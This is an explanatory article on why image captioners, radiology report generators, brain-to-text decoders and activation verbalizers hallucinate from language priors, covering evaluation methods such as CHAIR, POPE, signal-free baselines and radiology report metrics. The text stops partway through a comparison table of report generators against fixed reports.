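# When systems that describe images, scans, brain activity or model activations follow language priors instead of the signal

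## How a describer combines a signal with what it already expects

A describer is a trained system that takes a non-linguistic input, the signal, and writes text about it. The signal may be a photograph, a medical scan, a recording of brain activity, or the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a sentence. Describers write fluently because they contain a language model, which has learned from a large body of text how words tend to follow one another. A sentence can therefore appear in a description because the signal supports it or because similar sentences are usually true, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone.

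A hallucination is a statement in a description that the signal does not support. Researchers who work on language-model activations call this confabulation. Most descriptions mix supported and unsupported statements, so evaluators break them into claims, which are single statements that someone can check. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The picture contains broccoli but no fork, so the claim about the fork is a hallucination.

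### Four kinds of describer

An image captioner describes a photograph in a sentence or a paragraph. Anyone who can see the photograph can check the description, but blind and partially sighted users, who depend on captions most, cannot.

Radiology report generators take one or more scans, often together with the patient's history. The model in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, accepts images mixed with text and drafts reports on mammograms and on plain X-rays of most parts of the body. Checking such a report takes a radiologist. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared the output of five generators with reports written by radiologists. In one case, a generator left out a large pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that the others described. Another generator listed the lung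 tissue collapsed by the trapped air as a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation.

Brain-to-text decoders take signals from electrodes on the scalp (EEG), blood flow in the brain (functional MRI, or fMRI) or implanted electrodes, and return words that the person heard, read or tried to speak. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that the text may be a choice among given candidates, an exact transcript or a reconstruction of the meaning, and that each needs its own test. Nobody can read the sentence directly from the recording. An experimenter who chose what the participant heard or read knows the correct words, but only the participant knows the words of silent inner speech.

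Activation verbalizers are language models that put another language model's activations into words. The model under study is called the target model, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one token, a word or piece of a word. Some verbalizers answer questions, like those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), and others write free text, like those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check an explanation of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. A reader can catch invented details about the target's input by looking at the input text. For example, one explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. But the reader has no similar record for checking claims about the target's internal reasoning. The full paper, *Natural Language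 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), calls the target's beliefs unobservable and instead tests whether the explanations vary as expected when the input changes.

### The shared design

Most of these systems combine an encoder, which turns the signal into vectors of a size that a language model can accept, with a language model that writes the text. The EEG decoder examined in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes 840 numbers for each word the participant's eyes rested on, passes them through a six-layer encoder and hands the result to BART, a pretrained text generator. The system in *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) compresses fMRI recordings into a fixed number of vectors and feeds these, through added attention layers, into a small Llama model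 whose own weights are left unchanged. A verbalizer can work with little or no encoder because activations are already vectors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore treats activations as another input modality alongside text.

The language model writes one token at a time. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out, it assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and a signal enters as extra context that shifts each of these probabilities:

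p(text | signal) = p(t₁ | signal) × p(t₂ | t₁, signal) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂, signal) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the probability of reference descriptions, which are usually written by people. To predict each token, the model can use both the signal and the preceding words. For example, "surfboard" is a good guess after "a man standing on a beach holding a", even without the picture.

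During training, the describer gets the correct earlier words from the reference as it predicts each next word. This is called teacher forcing, and it is a normal, efficient way to train. It is misleading in an evaluation, because the describer gets most of the answer while producing it. With teacher forcing, the BART-based decoder that Jo and colleagues tested scored 39.31 on BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the reference. Without it, the decoder scored 13.69 and often began its output with "He was", whatever the participant had read. With teacher forcing and random numbers in place of the EEG, it scored 39.34. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still depend on teacher-forced evaluation.

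A describer trained on reference descriptions also learns to write whatever they contain, including things the signal could never show. Radiologists write "unchanged from prior exam" because they can see the earlier scan. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) shows that models trained on these reports without the earlier scans learn to write such comparisons anyway. Such a sentence is a hallucination even if it happens to be true, because nothing in the single scan supports it.

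### The prior and the likelihood

Bayes' rule splits the probability of a description into parts:

log p(text | signal) = log p(text) + log p(signal | text) − log p(signal)

The language prior, log p(text), measures how probable the text is before the describer considers the signal. The likelihood, log p(signal | text), measures how well the text accounts for the signal, so it is high when scans or pictures that fit the text tend to look like the one at hand. The last term, log p(signal), measures how common the signal is overall. It is the same for every candidate text, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

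*Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early fMRI decoder that handles expectations and signal in separate components. A language model proposes word sequences, and an encoding model predicts the brain response each sequence would cause. The decoder then compares these predictions with the recording. More commonly, a single network computes p(text | signal) directly, and the two contributions can't be distinguished from its output.

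Subtracting the prior from both sides leaves log p(text | signal) − log p(text), which measures how much this signal raised or lowered the probability of this text. *MASS* (2025) uses this quantity, known as pointwise mutual information, to match captions to images, because a captioner can give a frequent phrase a high probability whether or not it fits the picture. If the difference is zero for every text and every signal, the two are statistically independent, and the text carries no information about the signal even if it reads plausibly and is often correct. Such text lacks instance-specific content, meaning statements that are true of this signal and would differ for another one.

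*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates the prior by averaging a captioner's probabilities over many images, or over images of pure noise. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines it as the probability of the output given the text prompt alone, so the prior depends on how the question is worded. For example, the question "Where is the fracture?" makes the system likely to report a fracture even without an X-ray.

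Lin and colleagues show that a describer should keep its prior when descriptions are as frequent in use as they were in training, so the right score is p(text | signal). When every candidate is equally likely beforehand, the prior should be removed by dividing that score by p(text). In their example, a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, but p(text) is slightly higher for the wrong caption, "people are cooking in a kitchen". For situations in between, they divide by p(text) raised to a power between 0 and 1, because full division tends to score rare texts too highly.

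### A finding present in one scan in twenty

Suppose a finding is present in 5% of scans, so the odds of it are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the visible evidence is in a scan with the finding than in one without it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds of the finding | Probability | Most probable report |
|---|---|---|---|
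| 1 (no evidence) | 1 to 19 | 5% | absent |
| 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% | absent |
| 19 | 19 to 19 | 50% | tie |
| 100 | 100 to 19 | 84% | present |

With a ratio of 4, "absent" is the better one-word report. It will be wrong for about one such scan in six, but the describer has made no mistake, because the evidence was too weak to overturn the prior. A describer that still writes "absent" at a ratio of 100 has failed, because evidence that strong should have overturned the prior.

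Another problem appears only across many scans. Suppose a faint shadow appears in 80% of scans with the finding and 20% of scans without it, a ratio of 4. Among 1,000 scans, 40 of the 50 with the finding have the shadow, and so do 190 of the 950 without it. A describer that always writes the most probable sentence writes "absent" for all 1,000. It is right 950 times but misses all 50 cases. Even if it computes every probability perfectly, its output doesn't depend on the signal, because at the last step it turns a 17% probability of the finding into "absent". If it instead wrote "possible" for the 230 scans with the shadow, readers would learn of the evidence. In medicine, that is often the better report, because a missed disease usually does more harm than a second look.

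Real generators lose rare findings in this way, though the cause can be hard to identify. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, tested four generators of chest CT reports. The reports mentioned 19% to 30% of the findings present from the most common quarter of conditions, but only 0% to 9% from the rarest quarter. Weak evidence in the scans cannot fully explain this, because the researchers' own system, which detects findings before it writes, caught 63% of the rare ones on the same dataset. Its overall precision (0.41) was within the range of the other four (0.14 to 0.49), so it was not simply flagging everything. However, it used its own image encoder, so the other generators' encoders may not have passed on the evidence.

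A describer's prior need not equal the true rate of the finding, as it does in the invented example. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they had never supplied, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Diseases clearly outnumbered normal results, with heart attacks and melanoma among the frequent answers, so a describer that falls back on its prior will not necessarily be cautious. The CT generators lean towards "normal" instead, presumably because the texts and prompts behind these systems differ.

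### Prior-driven errors and misperception

A describer can also be wrong because its encoder misrepresents the signal. If glare makes a spoon look like a fork and the encoder represents it as one, the caption "a fork" is a misperception, because the likelihood itself favours the wrong text. In a prior-driven error, the evidence favours the right text but the prior outweighs it, or there is no evidence and the prior alone determines the text. Both kinds of error produce hallucinations, but they need different repairs, since a better encoder won't help a describer that makes little use of its encoder's output.

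Rohrbach and colleagues separated the two by comparing each wrong object with the predictions of two simpler models. An image model predicted objects from the captioner's own visual features alone, and a language model predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For the plate of broccoli, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language model's. Errors also resembled the language model's early in training and the image model's later, which suggests that these captioners learned fluent English before they learned to use the picture.

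Those systems were small by present standards, but much larger ones still make prior-driven errors. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes tests on five vision-language models that had already answered questions about the visual evidence correctly. The researchers built 500 pairs by rewriting the accompanying text so that it referred to the same visual cues but made a different answer sound likely. Weakening the prior could change a model's final answer while its answers about the evidence stayed the same, so in those cases the error arose after the model had perceived the evidence correctly.

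### Correct statements that come from the prior

The describer that wrote "absent" 1,000 times was right 95% of the time. The scans support those 950 correct reports, so none of them is a hallucination, and neither a count of hallucinations nor the accuracy figure would reveal the problem. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object each question asked about with a different one and repeated the question. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, so a correct "yes" about the original picture was weak evidence that the model had used the object in it.

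The remedy is to measure how well a describer scores from its prior alone, by giving it no signal, noise, or a signal that belongs to another case. This score is called a signal-free baseline. The fMRI decoder of Suvakovic and colleagues picked the correct next word out of 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, where blind chance gives 1%. With the brain data set to zero, it scored about 43%. Compared with that baseline instead of chance, the decoder had recovered nothing useful from the brain. A signal can still affect the output without raising the score, and the researchers concluded that the fMRI input did influence the output, but too unreliably to improve it.

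Models often score well without the signal they are supposed to describe. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. A small text-only model they trained on chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays, beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10% on average. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) reports a similar result for estimating real-world measurements from a single photograph: on one of two test sets, no open vision-language model with the photograph did better than ChatGPT 5.5 without it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that a language model given only the target's input text could match verbalizers that had the activations.

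The way an evaluator removes the signal affects the baseline. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), withholding the image isolates how much a model relies on the phrasing of the question. Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when prompted as if it were there. An evaluator who announces the missing image will therefore get a lower baseline and overestimate how much the signal contributed.

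A baseline score is also an average over many cases, so a describer may beat it by a wide margin by using the signal for common, conspicuous things, while still filling in the rest of each description from the prior. The captioner did this when it put a fork beside the broccoli.

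## Checking captions for objects that are not in the image

Photographs are the easiest signals to check a description against, because anyone can list the objects in them. Rohrbach and colleagues, whose captioner mentioned a fork that was not in the broccoli photograph, automated this check with a score called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). CHAIR uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, such as dogs, forks and dining tables. People also wrote at least five captions for each photograph.

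### How CHAIR works

1. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and picks out the words that name objects. It handles compounds separately, so a "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
2. It maps synonyms to the 80 categories. "Player" becomes person, and "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all become dog. As *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out, a caption that says "dog" would otherwise count as wrong whenever the human captions say "puppy".
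3. It compares the resulting list with the objects in the photograph. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or if one of the human captions mentions it.
4. It computes two rates, one over object mentions and one over captions.

The third step needs both the object annotations and the human-written captions. Annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, while caption writers called both "table" and left out many other things in the scene. Rohrbach and colleagues got hallucination rates that were too high when they used either source alone.

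The two rates are:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Three invented captions show how they differ:

| Caption | Objects in the photograph | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman throws a frisbee to her puppy | person, frisbee, dog | person, frisbee, dog | none |
| A cat on a bed next to a laptop | cat, bed | cat, bed, laptop | laptop |
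| A pizza on a table with a knife and fork | pizza, dining table | pizza, dining table, knife, fork | knife, fork |

Three of the ten mentions are hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 30%. Two of the three captions contain a hallucination, so CHAIRs is 67%. The third caption has two errors but counts only once in CHAIRs.

Neither rate penalizes omissions. A captioner that wrote only "a pizza" for the third photograph would get a perfect score on it. The CC-Eval benchmark, described in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), therefore also reports coverage, or how many of the real objects a caption includes. CHAIR also gives full credit for correct guesses. Pizzas usually sit on tables, so a captioner could write "on a table" without using that part of the picture.

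### Better caption scores, more hallucinations

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to seven captioner designs of the time. Some received a single summary of the whole image, while others used attention, which let them weight different regions as they wrote each word. The researchers tested most designs both after training to predict the words of human captions and after further training to maximize CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption's wording matches human captions.

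Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object. Designs with better CIDEr scores generally hallucinated less, but this pattern often did not hold when captioners were trained directly for CIDEr. That training raised the CIDEr score of a captioner called TopDown from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

For example, TopDown described an animal in one photograph as a cat lying on the ground with a frisbee. The frisbee was there, but the animal was not a cat. When the researchers blocked the captioner from naming absent objects, it wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground". This caption contains no hallucinated object, but its CIDEr score was 17.4, compared with 37.0 for the first caption, because it no longer mentioned the frisbee.

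Human raters also cared about things that CIDEr does not measure. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with the raters' preferences, and combining it with CHAIRs raised the correlation to 0.32. That gain is small, and the combined score still predicts human preferences poorly.

### Attributing an error to vision or to the language prior

CHAIR counts errors but doesn't show what causes them, so Rohrbach and colleagues added two scores. One compares a captioning model's errors with the predictions of an image model, and the other compares them with the predictions of a language model.

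Image consistency is the probability P(word | image) that the image model gives to an object word. The image model is a classifier for the 80 objects. The researchers averaged this probability over the objects in a caption.

Language consistency is 1 divided by the rank that the language model gives the captioner's word among all the words that could come next. The language model is trained on MSCOCO captions without the pictures. For the last word of the broccoli caption, it ranked fork, spoon and bowl first, second and third, so "fork" scores 1 and "bowl" would have scored 1/3. The classifier also predicted a bowl, so "bowl" would have looked more like a visual error.

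The researchers then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. In this experiment, the full system hallucinated in 10.8% of captions. The figure rose to 14.2% without attention, and to 25.7% when they also removed information about where each feature lay in the picture. Better access to the picture reduced hallucinations and made the remaining errors less like the language model's and more like the classifier's.

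A harder test used pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. The share of TopDown's captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The captioners' image consistency fell in this test, while language consistency was similar across captioners, which the researchers attribute to a heavy language bias.

These scores work better for comparing captioners than for explaining a single mistake, because a word can be likely on both counts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, fed the finished caption back into the model, and checked whether it still predicted the hallucinated word at the same place. If it did, the preceding words were enough to produce the error. If the prediction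 changed, the picture had played some part, though the language prior may have contributed too. Feeding the caption back in this way, known as teacher forcing, is appropriate here because the test measures what the model would write from the earlier words alone.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) provides similar evidence from 5,000 captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small recent model. The model's hallucinated object words depended significantly less on the image than its correct ones did.

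### Asking about absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between caption length and hallucination, but their captions averaged about nine words. Large vision-language models can write much longer captions, and their CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Its average output grew from 64 to 91 words, and its CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Each additional object mentioned may be wrong, so CHAIRs tends to rise with length even if the error rate per object stays the same. Here the error rate per object (CHAIRi) also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%.

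Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent ones:

- **Random:** any objects that the photograph lacks.
- **Popular:** the most frequent objects in the whole collection that the photograph lacks.
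- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen that has none.

The random version is easy even for a model that makes little use of the picture. Because people appear in far more photographs than toasters do, a model can often be right by answering "yes" to common objects and "no" to rare ones. The popular version removes this advantage by asking about common objects that are missing. In the adversarial version, the rest of the scene also suggests the wrong answer. A model that infers the rest of a kitchen from a stove and a sink will report a refrigerator that isn't there. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) calls the adversarial version the most challenging because it targets reliance on language priors.

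Li and colleagues found evidence that models' captions mention absent objects that often appear with the ones in the image. When four models captioned photographs containing a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. Such findings have led other researchers to change how models learn about co-occurring objects.

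InstructBLIP, the best model in the study, shows the effect in POPE. The false "yes" rates below follow from the published recall and overall share of "yes" answers.

| How the absent objects were chosen | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94% | 16% | 89% |
| Popular | 94% | 31% | 81% |
| Adversarial | 93% | 45% | 74% |

The model recognized objects that were in the image equally well in all three versions. Its accuracy dropped almost entirely because it reported objects that were absent.

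### How a model that always says yes would score

Half of POPE's answers are "yes", so a model that always says yes is right half the time. Its recall, the share of present objects it reports, is 100%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 50%. POPE's main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667

A model that always answers "yes" can get an F1 score of 67 out of 100 while ignoring both the picture and the question. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the 2023 study, did this in the popular and adversarial versions of the test. A model that always answered "no" would also have 50% accuracy, but its F1 would be 0 because it would find no objects. Evaluators therefore need to report the share of "yes" answers alongside F1.

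This also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of each test on LLaVA and found that POPE's results varied much less than CHAIR's, with F1 staying between 66.7 and 68.7. But LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions in their main tests, and a model that nearly always says yes will get a stable score however the question is phrased.

The evidence that the answers match what models write in captions is stronger. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" when asked about 1,445 objects, and only five of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions.

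### Wrong labels and misread answers

Both tests repeat the errors of the people who labelled the photographs. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 POPE images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original annotators had marked parsley on a plate as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle, and had overlooked people in the background.

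A false "yes" label is especially harmful in a test of language priors, because a model that guesses broccoli from seeing a plate of food is marked right, while one that correctly recognizes parsley is marked wrong. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. Many of the models correctly answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions, so POPE can no longer separate good models well.

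Evaluators can estimate how much bad labels affect CHAIR scores by also scoring human captions, which *From Pixels to Prompts* describes as a common practice. They have to exclude the caption being scored from the reference list, because CHAIR would otherwise count every object in that caption as present.

The software that reads a model's answer can cause errors as large as the model's own. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) examines a shortcut that compares the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, "yes" and "no". The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5-7B has several entries for each word, which differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes first. In 9,000 questions, the model never produced either of the two entries that the shortcut compares.

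In the adversarial version, the shortcut counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers were the same. Jayakumar and Thilak then checked six papers that reported improvements on this test. Five reported gains smaller than this 6.1-point difference, and none of the six stated how it had read the answers. The gains may still be real, but scores from different papers cannot safely be compared.

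### Objects outside the list

CHAIR can detect only the 80 objects on its list, so it misses a violin that is in the caption but not in the image. It also matches words regardless of their meaning in the sentence, so it can count the colour orange as the fruit.

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model, which extracts visible objects from the caption and from the human reference captions. An object detector adds objects from the photograph to the reference objects. If the caption says there "may be" a frisbee, ALOHa does not penalize the frisbee, and for "fork or knife" it accepts either. It then pairs each object in the caption with a reference object so that the pairs are as similar in meaning as possible. An object with a low similarity is probably hallucinated, and the lowest similarity is the caption's score.

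The researchers tested CHAIR and ALOHa on captions in which a program had replaced a real object with a similar one. For MSCOCO objects, CHAIR identified the false object 79% of the time and ALOHa 40%. For a collection with many objects outside the MSCOCO list, CHAIR identified it 14% of the time and ALOHa 45%. On real captions that experts had labelled, CHAIR found the error in 7% of the faulty ones and ALOHa in 20%. Those captions also contained wrong verbs and relations, which neither method was designed to find.

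Matching by meaning can miss a hallucinated object that is similar to a real one. In one example, ALOHa gave a hallucinated electric guitar a high similarity to the acoustic guitar in the references. Hallucinations that come from the language prior often have this kind of similarity because they tend to fit the scene. ALOHa also needs good reference captions, and its results can change when the provider of its language model updates or withdraws the model.

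Other successors also widen the range of pictures. OpenCHAIR uses a language model to judge matches and, according to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), creates its test images with an image generator to include more varied objects. *DASH* (2025) searches a huge web collection for real pictures in which a model reports an absent object, then groups similar pictures to show which kinds of scene regularly trigger the same false report.

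### Hallucination in recent models

Small open models still often mention objects that are not in the image. Chen and colleagues ran CHAIR on captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, counting only the first mention of each object and leaving out "orange". They found that 15.1% of the objects in Gemma-4-E4B's captions were hallucinated, compared with 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model from 2023.

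These figures are higher than the 5% to 13% of object mentions that Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018, but the newer captions are much longer and name more small and obscure objects, so the increase does not show that captioners have become worse. InstructBLIP's rate varied widely with the conditions. It was about 2.5% when Li and colleagues asked for short texts and got seven or eight words, and 26.2% in the study by Chen and colleagues.

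Large proprietary models do better than small open ones, though the available tests use yes/no questions. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models about unusual objects that were present and expected objects that had been edited out of the picture. Most questions came with a misleading claim, for example that the user was "certain" an object was absent. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89% correctly, GPT-5.2 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 85%, while the best open model reached 74%. When GPT-5.2 answered yes, it was right 98% of the time, but it answered yes for only 81% of the objects that were present. Most of its errors were therefore missed objects, which a count of invented objects would not include.

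The same study separated poor vision from susceptibility to misleading text. With close-up views and no misleading claim, the older InstructBLIP-7B recognized 89% of the objects, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6. On a 100-point scale for resisting misleading claims in the prompt, InstructBLIP scored 8 and Claude scored 81. This scale therefore measures resistance to a user's suggestion more than reliance on what the model learned in training.

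Tests with several images are harder. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.1% across 29 models. The two best, both from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.4%) and GPT-5 (63.1%).

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so readers who have only the caption can use an object's position as a rough guide to whether it is real. Chen and colleagues found that position alone separated real from hallucinated objects almost as well as the best of seven methods that use the model's internal signals or output probabilities. Hallucinated objects may come late because models describe large, obvious objects first and then ones they can barely detect, or because the objects already named make the model more likely to name others.

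An object's position in the caption is no longer a good guide to whether it was hallucinated when the order of description changes. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations moved towards the beginning of the caption, and two of the seven detection methods performed little better than chance. Those two had also worked almost as well with a blank image in place of the photograph, so they had been relying on an object's position in the caption instead of checking it against the picture.

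## Checking radiology reports for findings that are not in the scan

CHAIR penalizes a captioner for naming objects that are absent. Most statements in a chest X-ray report are negative, such as "no pneumothorax" or "no pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). A report generator that follows its language prior will therefore often make the opposite mistake and write the usual negative sentence about a scan that shows disease.

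Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, trace the problem to the way radiologists write. Nearly every report covers the heart, the lungs, heart-related lung problems and the bones, in standard phrases. Few patients have abnormalities under all of these headings, so even a sick patient's report repeats much of a normal one, though the referring doctor needs the one sentence that differs. About 70% of the reports in the Indiana University collection they used were entirely normal.

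Models that write chest X-ray reports are less reliable on rare diseases, as are models that write CT reports. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), the generator's precision for a disease rose with the number of training reports that mentioned it. The best-scoring outputs in *MAIRA-1* (2023) were mostly for scans without findings, where reports follow a standard format.

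### A fixed report on ten invented scans

Suppose a test set has ten X-rays, seven of them normal, and a generator writes the same report for all ten: "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. No effusion or pneumothorax." The table shows how many of these 14 words also occur in the radiologist's report.

| Radiologist's report | Scans | Matching words | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 7 | 14 of 14 | nothing |
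| The heart is enlarged. The lungs are clear. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 1 | 11 of 14 | enlarged heart |
| The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. Small left effusion. No pneumothorax. | 1 | 13 of 14 | effusion |
| The heart is normal in size. Right lower lobe opacity. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 1 | 10 of 14 | opacity |

Over the ten scans, 132 of 140 words match, so a generator that missed every disease gets a BLEU-1 score of 94 out of 100. A better generator could easily score lower. "Normal cardiac silhouette. Clear lungs. Unremarkable pleural spaces" would correctly describe a normal scan, but only three of its eight words would match.

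Checking diagnoses instead of words does not help if the score is plain accuracy. These reports cover four conditions (enlarged heart, opacity, effusion and pneumothorax), so ten scans give 40 yes-or-no judgements. The fixed report gets 37 of them right, or 92.5%, but its F1 is 0 because it misses all three findings that are present. Guessing can also raise F1. A fixed report that listed all four conditions every time would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 7.5% and an F1 of 0.14. Both scores should therefore be compared with those of a baseline that does not use the scan.

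### What each score catches

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU reward standard phrasing. Babar and colleagues point out that a single wrong negation can reverse the diagnosis while barely lowering the score.

CheXbert is a program that labels a report for 14 common chest findings. Evaluators compare the labels of the generated report with those of the radiologist's report. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, they usually calculate F1 over all 14 findings or over five key ones: collapsed lung tissue, enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion. The labels don't include a finding's location and, like CHAIR's 80 objects, are limited to a fixed list.

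RadGraph F1 compares smaller pieces of the reports, namely clinical entities, such as "effusion" and "left", and the relations between them. A model extracts these from both reports, and the score is the average of the F1 for matching entities and the F1 for matching relations (*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*). Entities have to match in wording, so a correct synonym can count as an error. The extraction model also makes mistakes. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, puts the extraction model's own F1 at 0.73 to 0.82, so even a faithful report cannot be expected to score 1.

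Newer scores use a language model as the judge. *GREEN* (2024) compares the generated report with the radiologist's, sorts the errors into six types, and marks each error as clinically significant or not. Its judge was trained on GPT-4's analyses of artificially altered reports, so it may repeat GPT-4's mistakes. RadFact, used in *MAIRA-2* (2024), checks whether each report supports the phrases in the other. Its logical precision is the share of generated phrases that the radiologist's report supports, which is the closest of all these measures to a hallucination rate over claims. Its logical recall is the share of the radiologist's phrases that the generated report supports. One MAIRA-2 report had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.75.

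Suppose the radiologist wrote "small left pleural effusion". If the software behind each score reads the text correctly, the scores should respond like this:

| Generated text | BLEU | CheXbert | RadGraph F1 | GREEN and RadFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no left pleural effusion" | small penalty | error | error | error |
| "small right pleural effusion" | small penalty | no error | error | error |
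| "a little fluid around the left lung" (correct) | large penalty | no error | error | no error |

Automatic scores for radiology reports show moderate agreement with radiologists at best. *Faithful AI in Medicine* summarizes a comparison by Yu and colleagues, in which BLEU and an F1 based on CheXpert, a rule-based labeller, did not match radiologists' judgements. RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, did better. Alzughaibi cites a Kendall correlation of about 0.51 to 0.53 between these two scores and the errors that radiologists counted. Without ties, a correlation of 0.52 means that the score and the radiologists rank 76% of report pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. RadCliQ, which combines several of these scores, agreed with radiologists most closely.

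A well-worded summary is weak evidence that the details are right. Alzughaibi had the model RadVLM write reports for 3,000 chest X-rays, and the detailed findings had an average RadGraph F1 of 0.25. When a summary's BERTScore was one standard deviation higher, the F1 for the detailed findings was only about 0.03 higher on average.

Blinded expert ratings avoid many of these problems but take far more work. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, five radiologists with 8 to 15 years of experience rated reports on 300 cases without knowing which reports the model had written.

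All the automatic scores above use the radiologist's report as the ground truth for the scan, but the report may not match the scan. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) points out that an ultrasound report may summarize parts of the examination that nobody saved as images. A generator that correctly guesses what the report says about those parts gets credit for content that was not in its input images. The paper proposes checking each statement against the saved images and training only on the statements that pass.

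*RadRef* (2026) checks findings without a reference report by asking a medical vision-language model two opposite questions: "Is {finding} present in the chest X-ray?" and "Is the chest X-ray free of {finding}?" A model that tends to say yes will contradict itself by agreeing with both. But the answers will not conflict if the model consistently assumes the scan is normal, so they still need to be tested with the wrong scan.

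### Report generators against fixed reports

Babar and colleagues tried the fixed report on real data by searching the training reports for the one that scored best when used for every patient. They built a second, ungrammatical report by joining the most frequent words and word pairs. They compared both with trained generators on five random splits of the Indiana collection, each with 250 test cases. Label accuracy here is the share of CheXpert labels that match those of the radiologist's report.

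| Source of the report | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
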